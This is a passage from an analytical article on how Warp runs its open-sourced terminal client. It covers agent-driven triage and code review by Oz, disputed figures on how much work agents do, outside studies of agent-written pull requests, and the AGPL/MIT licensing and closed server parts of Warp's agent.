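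The second file also partly addresses Alex Isa's worry about specs from people who don't know the code. Anyone who has to describe how Warp stores command history, citing particular files and lines, has a fair chance of discovering that crash recovery depends on it. But if an agent writes the description and the contributor can't judge it, only Warp's staff can notice what is missing.

### Writing the code

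Contributors can write the code with any agent or by hand. The repository includes specs and instruction files that other companies' agents can also read. Contributors who want Oz to write the code can ask the maintainers, and if they approve, Warp pays for the run.

Whoever writes the code must also supply tests. A bug fix should come with a test that would have caught the bug. For features, Warp wants tests that go through whole tasks as a user would, and it wants more of them than before because agents now do much of the test writing. The contributor then runs a script to check formatting and run the tests, adds a line for the release notes, and opens the pull request.

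Since June at the latest, Warp has also required proof that the contributor tried the change by hand. A small visual fix needs screenshots from before and after, and a larger or interactive one needs a screen recording with spoken commentary. This takes little effort and saves reviewers time. Automated tests can all pass when a button is half off the screen, but an engineer can see that in a few seconds of video. The commentary also makes it harder to submit something that no human has looked at.

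The same version of the guide has a rule, much like Ghostty's, that agents may write a contributor's code but should not converse on the contributor's behalf. Warp promises that its maintainers will personally talk to contributors, and asks for the same in return.

### Two reviews and a merge

Before any review, the automation checks whether the pull request belongs to an issue that is open for work. Fixed rules settle the clear cases and can close a pull request immediately. An agent handles cases where it is unclear which issue the change matches.

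Oz then reviews the code for correctness, style and tests, and compares it with the issue and any spec. If Oz requests changes, the contributor makes them and can comment "/oz-review" up to three times to request another review. Oz must approve the code before it requests a review from a Warp engineer who knows that part of the program. If the engineer also requests changes, Oz must approve the revised code before the engineer reviews it again.

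A pull request from the contributor sebryu (2026) shows that the process can be quick. Oz reported "0 critical, 0 important, 0 suggestions" and approved it, and the bot requested a human review on 1 May. A Warp engineer, captainsafia, merged it the same day, after 27 automated checks passed.

Oz reviews changes first, so Warp's engineers normally don't see the ones it rejects. This saves them time if most of the rejected code is bad. But Oz can be wrong, and then the contributor has to make the changes Oz wants, appeal to the maintainers or give up. Warp's staff learn of the mistake only if the contributor appeals. Under the guide, an engineer must also review everything Oz approves.

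After the merge, an agent drafts the release notes and credits outside contributors, and a person can revise the draft. In the notes for 15 October, Warp (2026) credited arihanv with a keyboard shortcut that switches between the raw and formatted views of a Markdown file.

Warp's public dashboard, build.warp.dev, lets people follow development without tracking individual issues. It shows which features are in progress and who has contributed most. Visitors can also sign in to track their own issues and open a running agent's session in a browser version of Warp. In early December, the dashboard also charted the issues opened and the pull requests opened and merged over the previous month. Few companies let outsiders watch their development this closely, though a live session is more useful to someone who can already read code.

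### How the rules tightened by June

Warp changed much more of the guide than the rule on bugs in the project's first weeks. The table compares the early version with the one in place by 19 June.

| | Early May | Mid-June |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Open for code once triage confirms them | Open only if the report is clear enough to act on |
| Testing by hand | No proof required | Screenshots or a narrated recording |
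| Work Warp keeps for itself | No label | Oz rejects outside pull requests for it |
| Pull request without an issue | No instructions | Contributor must find or file an issue and link it |
| Engineer asks for changes | No separate rule | Contributor must pass Oz's review again first |
| Contributor goes quiet after a request for changes | No deadline | Reminders after 7 and 10 days, closure after about 14 |
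| Regular contributors | Warp may invite them to manage labels and assign work to Oz | Section removed |

Nearly all of these changes either reduce how much reaches Warp's engineers or get contributors to do more first, as one would expect if review had become the bottleneck. In his May article, Lloyd listed "how to keep scaling the review process internally" among the problems Warp hadn't solved.

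The last row is harder to explain. Open-source projects usually gain reviewers by promoting good contributors, and the early guide included a first step towards that. Warp may still do this informally, but by June it had stopped advertising the option.

### How Warp corrects its agents

The instruction files are called skills, and an agent looks one up when it needs it. Warp keeps the general skills separate from each repository's companion files, which can adjust only certain things, such as labels, typical questions and known duplicates. This lets Warp improve triage for every project that uses Oz without overwriting project-specific details.

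The company also uses agents to revise the skills. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026), an article for Anthropic that followed its May webinar with Lloyd, explains the method. The method began with Warp's code review agent, whose unhelpful comments annoyed the engineers. They rewrote its instructions by hand each time they saw it fail, and the results improved, but they couldn't keep this up. The underlying problem was that an agent doesn't retain corrections after its session ends.

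Segner illustrates the solution with a sample issue. The triage agent handled it well but failed to add the ready-to-spec label. What happened next went like this:

1. A maintainer commented on the issue, explaining which label was missing and why it belonged there.
2. A second agent, which runs on a schedule, gathered recent issues with comments of this kind.
3. It drafted the smallest edit to the triage skill that would cover the complaint. From then on, the first agent should add the label when an issue describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the solution should look like.
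4. It submitted the edit as a pull request and listed the comments that had prompted it.
5. A person reviewed and merged the edit, and the triage agent used the new text on its next run.

The name "self-improving" slightly overstates what the method does, because the AI model stays the same. The improvements go into a text file, and a person has to approve them. Using a text file is the method's main attraction, because anyone can read exactly what changed and undo it.

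Warp's April write-up describes weekly runs of this kind for triage, code review and duplicates, and Segner also included spec-writing by August. Warp left the list of known duplicates in *dedupe-issue-local* empty. The weekly run was meant to add to it whenever maintainers repeatedly closed reports as duplicates of the same earlier one.

Lloyd told Segner that a few detailed comments from someone who knows the subject can be more useful than many quick ratings. If an engineer describes the project's naming convention for global variables, the agent can use it in every later review, while a thumbs down doesn't include a reason. Warp also assumes that some feedback will be wrong, so it advises teams to limit whose comments count and to keep a person in the process.

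The method can only correct mistakes that someone notices and comments on. If Oz and the engineer both miss a fault, the review skill stays as it was. Likewise, if the agent leaves a good feature request unlabelled and no maintainer opens it, that mistake goes uncorrected. Segner suggests judging the whole system by the time to merge, the number of contributors and the cost, but gives no figures from before and after Warp adopted it. It's plausible that Warp's corrections to its agents help, but without those figures we can't tell by how much.

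### Issue #9545, from report to merge

Lloyd followed one contribution from start to finish in his May article. Sagar Dagdu was running Claude Code inside Warp and dragged an image into the session. Warp typed the file's path as text, although Claude Code attached images when he pasted them with Cmd+V.

Dagdu filed issue #9545 with steps to reproduce the problem and a video. He had also read Warp's source code and found where it handled dragging and pasting differently. Within minutes, Oz had rated the bug as highly reproducible, agreed with his diagnosis, listed the four relevant files, checked for duplicates and routed the issue to the right teams. Because this was a bug, he could go straight to writing code.

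His first fix sent the image to Warp's own attachment system, so Claude Code didn't receive it. He redesigned the fix to work like Cmd+V. Warp puts the image on the clipboard, then sends Claude Code the keystroke for "paste".

Oz reviewed the new version and found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two events happen in a particular order. If the user drags in a large image and Claude Code closes before Warp has finished reading the file, Warp may send the "paste" keystroke to whatever is now running in the terminal, such as the command line. Repeated manual testing could miss this bug, and a tired human reviewer could easily overlook it.

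Dagdu corrected it. A Warp engineer then tried the feature, recorded a video of the result, asked for videos from before and after the change, and commented on the code in detail. After several rounds of review with Oz and the engineer, Warp merged the fix, five days after the original report.

As Lloyd says, this is an example of agents and people building software together. Dagdu found the cause, redesigned the solution and submitted the fix, though Lloyd doesn't mention whether Dagdu used a coding agent of his own. Oz sorted the report and checked the code, so the case is decent evidence that it can do those two jobs. It isn't much of a test of Warp's larger promise that people can contribute without knowing the codebase or how to program, because Dagdu knew both and, in Lloyd's words, "essentially wrote the technical spec in the bug report".

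The engineer also put a lot of work into the drag-and-drop fix, including a video, detailed comments and several rounds of review. Lloyd doesn't say how many hours that took, or how many it would have taken to fix the bug in-house. But Dagdu came back to fix the way Warp detects Xcode, Apple's programming tools, and to improve the skill behind /feedback. The Godot Foundation fears that patient reviewing will no longer lead to this kind of further contribution when newcomers leave the thinking to AI.

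## How much of the work agents do, and how well

Published figures for the agents' share of Warp's work range from 20% to 90%. Nearly every figure measures something different, so they don't contradict one another.

According to OpenAI's customer story of 27 May, agents "co-create" around 90% of the pull requests in Warp's own engineering organisation. A panel at the top of the same page uses the phrase "created with agents" instead. Under either wording, a pull request presumably counts if an agent took any part in it, whether the engineer wrote the feature by hand and asked an agent for the tests, or typed a single sentence and approved whatever the agent produced. The figure excludes pull requests from contributors who don't work for Warp.

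Around the time of the release, Warp estimated that Oz managed about 60% of merged pull requests. This figure covers only changes that Warp accepted, and only Oz's role, not that of the other agents its engineers use. Oz could have managed a pull request by triaging the issue and reviewing the code, while a person or another company's agent wrote every line. Outsiders had only just gained access to the code, so the 60% probably describes mostly the staff's own work.

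Warp also counted more than 6,700 agents that its team created in a month to manage the software, plus 20 scheduled automations that clean up the code every day. The team would have had to create over 200 agents a day, so the figure almost certainly counts separate runs rather than separately designed agents. A single pull request may need half a dozen runs. A run that searches for duplicate issues and finds none counts as much as one that builds a feature, so the figure measures activity and, indirectly, cost.

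### Where the 20–30% comes from

People also claim that 20–30% of Warp's pull requests run through "factories", or chains of agents. The claim seems to come from Lloyd, who wrote in *A guide to cloud software factories for engineering leaders* that "the Warp team automates 20-30% of all PRs". Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026) has an entry for 7 July that matches the guide.

The share of pull requests that pass through Warp's factory at some point may be well above the 30% it automates. In a memo to his staff, *We are now factory engineers, not product engineers*, Lloyd defined an automatic change as one where "an agent has done all the work", from triage to monitoring. But in the guide, he wrote that most issues agents can't handle alone still allow some automation, such as an agent's review.

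The figure also looks like an estimate. In the guide, Lloyd uses the same 20–30% for a different quantity, the share of issues in general that agents can take all the way to release. In the memo, written when the repository had about 60,000 stars, he told staff to start tracking the percentage of fully automated tasks and what they cost, and added, "We are not yet doing that." In an interview with Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, he used 20% as a starting point from which a company might work up to 60%. By the launch of Warp's commercial factory product, his figure in *Introducing Warp Factories* had become "about 30% of our tasks".

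Aloke Desai, Warp's head of product engineering, described another measure on Dev Interrupted's podcast panel *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026). Warp has an "autonomy score" of 80%, meaning that for 80% of the work that goes through the factory, no person has to step in and commit code, with or without another agent's help. People can still rewrite the spec, comment on the code and refuse to merge it without lowering the score. Desai thinks they should do these things, and calls it "a feature, not a bug" when an agent asks a person to review something.

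A person probably still looks at every change described as "automated." Under Warp's contribution guide, an engineer reviews every pull request that Oz approves. According to eWeek's *Warp Launches AI Software Factory to Orchestrate Coding Agents*, a person must also merge pull requests in Warp Factories, although Lloyd's launch post mentions merging a simple fix directly as an option.

### How all the percentages can be true at once

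Suppose a company merges 100 pull requests in a month, 80 from staff and 20 from outsiders:

| Invented case | Pull requests | Staff "co-created" with an agent? | "Managed" by Oz? | "Automated"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer works with an agent on a laptop, without Oz | 32 | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer works with an agent, and Oz reviews the code | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oz does everything, and an engineer approves it | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
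| Engineer writes the code by hand, without Oz | 8 | No | No | No |
| Outsider writes the code, and Oz triages and reviews | 20 | Not counted | Yes | No |

Staff co-created 72 of their 80 pull requests (90%) with agents. Oz managed 60 of the 100 pull requests overall (60%) and automated 25. The 90% and 60% can't be added, because they are shares of different totals and 40 pull requests count towards both.

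In this example Oz wrote 25 of the 60 pull requests it managed. If it had also written first drafts of the other 35, which people then finished, none of the three percentages would change. Warp's figures are therefore compatible with Oz writing a quarter of the merged code or well over half of it. The real figures are harder to combine than the invented ones because they come from different months between April and the end of summer.

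### What outside contributors achieved

Less than a month after the release, Lloyd reported over 500 unique contributors and "hundreds of PRs" in the article that FOSS Force republished. That averages fewer than two pull requests per contributor, and one person, Anshul Garg, had shipped at least 16 in the first few days. Either nearly everyone else sent only one pull request, or the 500 include people who only filed issues. Lloyd doesn't define "contributor" or say how many of the pull requests Warp merged.

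Lloyd's examples are better evidence than the totals. Warp had trouble with input methods, the programs people use to type Chinese, Japanese or Korean, which turn several keystrokes into one character. Four contributors independently fixed input problems across macOS, Linux and Windows. Lloyd admitted this work would have sat in Warp's backlog for months. The example fits his argument well, because someone who types Korean every day can tell at once whether a fix works, while an engineer in New York who doesn't know the language may struggle to test it. Here outsiders probably supplied some of the checking Warp was short of, as well as the code.

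Another contributor got Warp to compile on FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, by changing 70 files across the codebase. The company was unlikely to do this itself soon. But compiling is only the first step in supporting a new system. Someone has to review the 70 files and then make sure later changes don't break them.

Lloyd doesn't mention whether agents wrote any of these contributions. Publishing the code brought Warp useful work, but an ordinary open-source release might have done the same.

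He acknowledged that the growing load of reviews remained a problem, and that Warp hadn't settled how to support local models and models users choose themselves, or where agents should stop and people take over.

### 1,300 issues waiting for code

In his memo, Lloyd called the open-source workflow "half-working". He had looked at the public dashboard and seen 1,300 issues marked as ready to implement. "[W]ell, what are we waiting for?" he asked, and proposed having agents implement them.

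Warp was probably waiting for review, among other things. If each of the 1,300 issues led to one pull request and an engineer spent an hour reviewing each, the reviews would take one person more than 32 weeks of full-time work, or about eight weeks at 15 minutes each. Some of the issues may also have been less ready than their labels suggested, since Warp had begun letting its triage agent mark bugs as ready.

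Anyone could have picked up the issues in the queue with any agent, but 1,300 were still there. Volunteers apparently come to fix what bothers them personally, like the input bugs, and are less interested in working through a company's list.

Warp's internal output seems to have been high by late summer. Shortly after Warp Factories launched, Kodithala wrote in *The missing feedback loop for software factories* that the company's own factory had "helped us ship over 300 PRs in the past week". At that rate, Warp could clear 1,300 issues in a little over four weeks if it did nothing else. But "helped us ship" is as vague as "managed", and Kodithala doesn't say how many of the 300 PRs changed the open-source client.

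None of these posts includes the numbers that would settle how much of the work agents do and how well: how many pull requests Warp rejected or later undid, how long a typical one took to merge, and how the merged ones divided between staff, outsiders and agents. The dashboard's charts of opened and merged pull requests give a rough idea of the acceptance rate, but they don't show who did the work or whether it lasted.

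Warp was still writing about code review in the autumn. Plushcap's *Warp Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists "Addressing the code review bottleneck" on 5 November. Eleven days later, Lloyd (2026), in *Overcoming challenges in software factory adoption*, suggested that getting developers excited about using a software factory might be a bigger challenge than building one. Developers who each had a private setup on a laptop have to accept working with agents in public, as a team. Warp writes these posts for prospective customers, so they are weak evidence about its own review queue.

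### Warp's evidence on quality

Warp measures the quality of its agents' work mostly with other agents. According to Kodithala, a "scorer" reads the full record of a run and grades it against written criteria, such as whether the new code contains needless complexity. By default it checks a quarter of runs. A dashboard pictured in the launch post for Warp Factories shows 93% for code quality, 96% for efficiency and a cost of $57.55 per pull request between April and July.

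A score of 93% depends on the criteria and on where the company sets the pass mark, so it doesn't mean that 93% of the code was free of bugs. An agent that grades code may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote it. Lloyd doesn't say which factory the numbers came from.

Warp's scorers found that one agent took 275 actions, repeatedly capturing the screen and zooming in, to verify a one-line change to a page's styling. They also found agents restructuring widely shared code to suit a single use. The first fault only wastes money, but the second gradually tangles a codebase, a danger that Warp had played down in April. The team merged more than ten corrections to its agents' instructions in a few days.

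Dex Horthy, who runs the coding-tool company HumanLayer, had a worse experience. He told the Dev Interrupted panel that for four or five months his team ran a "lights off" factory, in which people didn't review the code. The result was so messy that they decided rebuilding from scratch would be quicker. They used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and current models are much better. But his explanation doesn't depend on the model. Bad code stays in the product and makes every later change harder, whereas a badly made car has no effect on the next one.

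### What happened when the Claude Code team read less

The best figures on quality come from one of Warp's competitors. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

The team achieved this while moving most of the code reading to machines. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude tests the change and a second agent reviews it. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier rates the change's risk and sets how many people must approve it, from zero to two. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off features that misbehave.

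The number of reverts can rise even as the revert rate falls. If a team merges 1,000 pull requests and reverts 50, its rate is 5%. If it then merges 2,000 and the rate falls by 40% to 3%, it reverts 60. The team merges far more pull requests per revert, but someone still has to deal with the extra ten reverts. The rate could also fall because agents split work into smaller changes, each with less to go wrong. People mainly revert changes whose faults they notice soon, so reverts are a poor measure of the slow tangling that Horthy described.

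InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports some less flattering details from the same account. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewing agent spent most of its effort on existing code. The article's title refers to the team's view that nobody needs a complete mental picture of the codebase.

This is good evidence for Lloyd's claim that agents can write most of a serious product without its quality collapsing, but weaker evidence for the rest of Warp's plan. The Claude Code team measures human time directly, by approvals, comments and how long a change waits for a person, and treats reverts and incidents as the limit on how far it can cut that time. Warp could start doing the same right away. But the people who submit changes at Anthropic are colleagues who remain responsible for them after release, while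 a stranger who sends Warp a pull request may never come back.

### When strangers send the code

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, is a cautionary example. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) examines the project's pull requests. Bathija did the study for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's code. The project received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. It merged about 48% of them before the surge and less than 9.3% afterwards. One contributor submitted 106 in a day, typically three seconds apart.

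Even so, 9.3% of 3,400 is about 316 pull requests that OpenClaw merged each week, up from one before. It left some 3,000 a week unmerged. Greptile has an obvious interest in making the problem look big, but the pull requests are public and others can count them. The merge rates cover all contributions, not only those that agents wrote.

OpenClaw merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% of those from people with more than five. It merged 35% of refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, but only 9% of new features. Bathija concludes that understanding the codebase matters more than producing code. That may be right, but regular contributors probably also submit more of the refactors, so part of the gap between refactors and new features may come from who submitted them.

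A larger study, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It compared 40,214 pull requests from people and agents on 64 features. For both groups, the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of a merge. This is evidence against Warp's hope that good agents will give newcomers nearly the same chance as regulars, though projects may simply give people they know the benefit of the doubt.

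OpenClaw's contributors also duplicated one another's work. More than ten tried to add the same search service, four of them under identical titles, and six fixed the same bug in another search service. The same could happen at Warp, because it doesn't reserve issues for anyone.

In other respects, Warp's readiness labels and Oz's first review protect it better. Merge rates depend heavily on what a project lets people submit, so comparing Warp's rate with OpenClaw's is not a sound way to judge code quality.

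Academic studies have found much higher merge rates than OpenClaw's. Many use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that projects in the dataset with at least 500 stars merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%. For bug fixes alone, *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues that found a rejection rate of 46.41%. They classified 306 unmerged fixes and identified 14 reasons, some of which concerned relevance or the agent's provider, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad.

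Three features of AIDev limit what these rates can tell Warp:

- Much of the evidence is old. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) used a version from November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.
- A few products dominate. Among the 8,106 fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,338 and Claude Code only 115.
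- The data don't separate agents working alone from agents that a person directed, the same ambiguity as in Warp's "co-created".

### Who does the reading

Most of these projects review what agents send them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for those written by people. Projects also merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month. Some of the reviewers may be agents. He and colleagues, cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), report that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

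The load on people has still grown. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that the lines of code in each change submitted by a person rose by 106%. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code for someone to read. Agents account for more than 80% of the growth, and Meta's reviewers review a shrinking share of changes within a day. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads a new Harvard study by Chen and Stratton of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms as support for the same view.

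The most important finding for Warp is that developers who used AI for code review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This finding comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), which draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. It is only a correlation, and people who are already swamped may be the first to try AI review, but it is a reason not to expect Oz's reviews to solve the problem alone.

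The developers in that study found three other things most useful: support and staff time for reviewing, moving the burden to an earlier stage, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most. Warp's specs and readiness labels move work earlier, and Oz's first review saves some attention, though engineers still read every change, from one-line edits to 70-file ones. The Claude Code team's risk tiers go further in saving attention, but they would be harder for Warp to adopt because Warp takes code from people it doesn't know. Lloyd's posts don't include the number of engineers Warp assigns to reviewing or the hours they spend on it.

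## What the licence opens and what stays closed

Contributors can take the code for Warp's client and develop it without the company's reviewers, under the terms of two licences. Neither licence covers the code on Warp's servers, which run part of its own coding agent.

### What the AGPL and the MIT licence require

The AGPL lets anyone run, study, change, copy and sell the client, but anyone who gives another person a copy must also offer that person the complete source code under the same licence. The older GPL has the same rule, but it allows a company to modify a program and let the public use it on the company's own server without sharing the changes, because nobody receives a copy. The AGPL adds a network clause to cover this case. Anyone who modifies the program and lets others use it over a network must let those users download the modified source free of charge.

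Warp instead applies the MIT licence to the two crates (packages of Rust code) that make up its interface framework, warpui_core and warpui. The MIT licence requires only that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text.

| Case | Client code under the AGPL | The two MIT crates alone |
|---|---|---|
| A developer modifies a private copy | Allowed, with no duty to share | Allowed, with no duty to share |
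| A rival sells a modified client | Allowed, but buyers get the source and may pass it on | Allowed, and the rival may keep its code closed |
| A firm offers a modified client over the web | Allowed, but users must be able to get the modified source | Allowed, with no duty to share |

The rival can charge any price, but its first customer may put the source online or resell it for less. The rival would probably have to earn its money from something other than the code, such as a hosted service, as Warp does. If it took only the interface framework and wrote the rest itself, it could keep the whole product closed.

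What a firm owes when it offers the client over the web depends on where the client runs. Warp's dashboard opens agent sessions in a version of the client that runs in the visitor's browser. A firm that did this would be sending each visitor a copy, so it would owe them the source even if it had changed nothing. The network clause matters when the modified client runs on the firm's server and visitors only see its screen. Doolpa's *Warp Open-Sources Its Terminal Client Under AGPLv3* (2026) describes the clause as a duty to publish the changes. Strictly, the firm owes the source only to its users, any of whom may then publish it. Separate programs, such as the firm's billing system, can stay closed.

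The AGPL doesn't oblige Warp to open-source its server. Warp owns the code its staff write, so it can use that code however it likes without relying on the licence.

### What contributors sign

Warp doesn't automatically own code that outsiders write, so its rights to that code depend on what they agree to. *specs* (nigelpurvis, 2026), a pull request opened the day after the release, proposed a way to plug other companies' agents into Warp. A bot replied that Warp could review and merge the work only after its author had signed a Contributor License Agreement (CLA), a contract that sets out what the company may do with a contribution. Warp required this even though the pull request contained only a spec, and nigelpurvis signed the same day.

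The bot's message doesn't mention whether the agreement lets Warp release contributions under licences other than the AGPL. Many companies' agreements do, but a CLA can be much narrower. Whether Warp has this right may matter more to contributors than the choice between the AGPL and MIT.

If the agreement allows relicensing, Warp has options that nobody else has. It could sell the client on other terms to a company whose lawyers won't accept the AGPL. One Hacker News commenter recommended this combination, a strict public licence plus paid exceptions, to any developer who wants to be paid. Warp could also put a volunteer's fix for Korean typing into a closed product, or stop publishing new versions of the client. The versions already released would stay under the AGPL, so the community could continue developing the client from the last one.

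If the agreement doesn't allow relicensing, the AGPL binds Warp wherever it uses outsiders' code. To close the client, Warp would need permission from everyone whose code was still in it, or would have to rewrite that code. The FreeBSD contribution alone touched 70 files, and each merge of outside code makes closing the client harder. Contributors would then have some protection against a retreat like Sentry's, which Lloyd once told Changelog was impossible for a startup.

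### Where the open code ends

| Component | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Runs the terminal, editor and code review panel on the user's machine | Public, AGPL |
| Interface framework | Draws windows and text | Public, MIT |
| Themes and workflows | Supply colour schemes and reusable commands | Public, in separate repositories |
| Server | Handles accounts, AI requests and part of the agent | Closed |
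| Oz | Runs and coordinates agents in the cloud | Closed, apart from some skills and development environments |
| Warp Drive | Stores and shares commands, notebooks and prompts | Closed |

FOSS Force's *After Years of Teasing, Warp Finally Goes Open Source* describes Warp Drive as part of Oz's design, which is why it stayed proprietary. People can still publish their own notebooks and prompts from it.

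Warp's agent is only partly open. To act on a computer, an AI model needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. In *Local and arbitrary model support*, a discussion on its GitHub page, Warp explained that its harness is split between the open client and a server that is "not currently open". Moving all of it to the client would take a fair amount of work.

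A developer who maintains a fork under the name man-brain found the same thing when trying to do without the server. The developer first wrote a substitute for Warp's server, then tried to replace the part of the client that talks to it. Neither worked. Besides passing messages to a model, the server turned out to contain custom tools and the agent's main loop, in which the model requests an action, receives the result and selects the next action. The developer eventually wrote a new agent inside the client.

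Anyone can read the code that displays Warp's agent, but not all of the code that decides how the agent works. Under the release announcement on Warp's GitHub page, one user called the program "basically open source, but not open source at the same time", which is fair for the agent but too harsh for the terminal.

### Running Warp without an account

Anyone can build the client by downloading the repository and running two scripts. According to Warp's documentation, the ordinary terminal needs no login and works offline, but the first launch must be online. During that launch, Warp creates an ID to measure AI use, and attaches it to an anonymous account if the user doesn't log in.

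That description applies to Warp's own downloads. People who build from source can remove the first-launch step, and at least one fork has removed every sign-in screen. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that a Hacker News user blocked Warp's internet access and found that it would not start. If this was a first launch, the failure is consistent with Warp's documentation.

Warp's agent, voice input, team features and session sharing all need the company's servers. Warp Drive works partly offline, though some files may be read-only. People without a Warp account can still use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, because these are ordinary terminal programs that run in Warp with their own accounts. Lloyd told Hacker News he was "totally happy" for people to work this way.

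Warp can also change which features need an account. In *Lifting the login requirement*, Warp warned that it might later reserve some features for people who log in. Until April 2026, users of the closed program would have had to accept that. Now they can keep and improve an older version of the client, as long as the restricted feature doesn't depend on the server.

### Bringing one's own model

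On 20 May 2026, Warp began letting people on the free plan use their own access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, as paying customers already could. It also began accepting custom endpoints, which are the web addresses of other services that take requests in OpenAI's format. One such service is OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers through one account. Warp calls this bringing your own inference, where inference means running a model to get an answer.

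This gives users a choice of model and lets them pay the provider directly. It doesn't free them from Warp, because they still need to log in and every request takes the same route:

1. The client sends the prompt, its context and the user's key to Warp's servers.
2. Warp's servers pass the request to the chosen provider.
3. The answer returns through Warp's servers to the client.

Warp's *Custom inference endpoint*, in a version from late November, still rejects any address on the user's own machine or a private network, because Warp's servers couldn't reach it. To use a model running on a laptop, the user has to give it a public web address through a tunnelling service such as ngrok. Many people run models locally to keep their prompts on the machine, which this setup prevents. In the GitHub discussion, one user had expected their company's internal gateway to work but learned it had to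 be reachable from the internet. Another wrote that their employer would gladly buy a licence, but only if no data went to Warp.

Warp also sets smaller limits on using keys and subscriptions from other services. Its "Auto" setting, which picks a model for each task, uses Warp's own paid inference even if the user has entered a key for another service. Personal keys don't work for cloud agents, according to Warp's *Bring Your Own API Key*. Users can now connect a ChatGPT or SuperGrok subscription, but not a consumer Claude subscription.

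In May, Warp promised to add a lightweight harness to the open repository so that the client could talk directly to a local model. It also promised to support the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that would let other companies' agents use Warp's interface. Neither would need a login or Warp's servers. If Warp delivers both, anyone who builds the client from source could have a complete AI terminal without relying on the company.

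nigelpurvis had asked for the second feature three weeks before Warp promised it. Oz reviewed the spec twice and requested changes both times. In the second review it found that the proposed opening exchange of messages didn't follow the protocol, so no compliant agent would have understood it. It also objected that Warp would hand an unknown agent the settings for the user's other tools, which can contain passwords. These are reasonable objections, and they show that opening up the agent raises real engineering problems as well as commercial ones.

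### What the forks have achieved

The first independent version, zerx-lab's *OpenWarp*, appeared about a day after Warp's release. It keeps Warp's terminal but lets users connect any provider that accepts OpenAI's format, rewrite the agent's basic instructions and store all access keys locally. In early May it was still in early development and had no official release.

A critic on Hacker News called OpenWarp's name rude and possibly a trademark violation. The critic also doubted that a "community fork" could exist when the code had been public for 24 hours and had no community yet. The trademark concern is worth taking seriously, because permission to copy code doesn't automatically include permission to use a company's name.

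*vфrp* instead removes sign-in, the introductory screens and the AI features that depend on Warp. Its developers want the program to be much smaller than Warp's 400 megabytes. A script can check daily for a new version of Warp and have Codex reapply the fork's changes to it. Keeping up with the original used to be one of the main burdens of maintaining a fork, so this illustrates de Icaza's point that AI has made private copies easy to keep.

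man-brain's local agent also works, and its author uses it every day. But man-brain regrets the effort, doesn't want to maintain a fork and would prefer Warp to provide the feature. Another developer was still trying to connect Warp to Ollama, a program for running models locally.

These projects show that one person can remove Warp's account system or write a basic replacement for its agent. None of them replaces Oz or Warp Drive, and they look more like personal projects than rival communities. Doolpa reports 3,692 GitHub forks within the first week, but that figure doesn't measure how many rival projects exist, because it includes copies people make to send Warp a pull request.

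FOSS Force expected that tying the client to Oz would probably trigger a serious fork. A user in the GitHub discussion made a similar prediction and asked Warp to publish a minimal server before someone else's version took the lead. The threat of a fork gives Warp a reason to keep the client usable by itself. But the closed server weakens that threat, because a breakaway group would have to rebuild the agent first.

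### What Warp owed Alacritty

Warp's terminal itself started with code from Alacritty, an open-source terminal also written in Rust. Critics on Hacker News called Warp a tweaked fork of Alacritty, while Lloyd wrote that Alacritty's developers "helped us integrate" it. Because Warp didn't publish its change history, outsiders can't easily trace how much of Alacritty's code it started with and how much it has since replaced. One critic accused the company of removing the history to hide the connection, though Lloyd acknowledged the connection in the same thread.

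Alacritty uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which is permissive like the MIT licence. A company can sell a closed product that contains the code, as long as it keeps the required notices. Nobody in the thread showed that Warp had broken these terms.

The complaint was therefore a moral one. The Machine Herald quotes a user, shimman, who was angry that Warp had raised $50 million on the strength of Alacritty's work and given "zero money" back. Another suggested that $100,000 would have been fair and left Warp with $49.9 million. A third compared Warp to a guest at an expensive spa who doesn't tip because the staff have to bring the towels anyway.

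Warp's defenders replied that developers who want money or shared source code should choose a licence that requires it. Some blamed Alacritty's developers for not using the GPL, and others pointed out that the GPL doesn't require payment. Both are right. If Alacritty had used the GPL, Warp would have had to either offer users its terminal's source from the first version or write its own code from scratch, but it wouldn't have owed anyone money.

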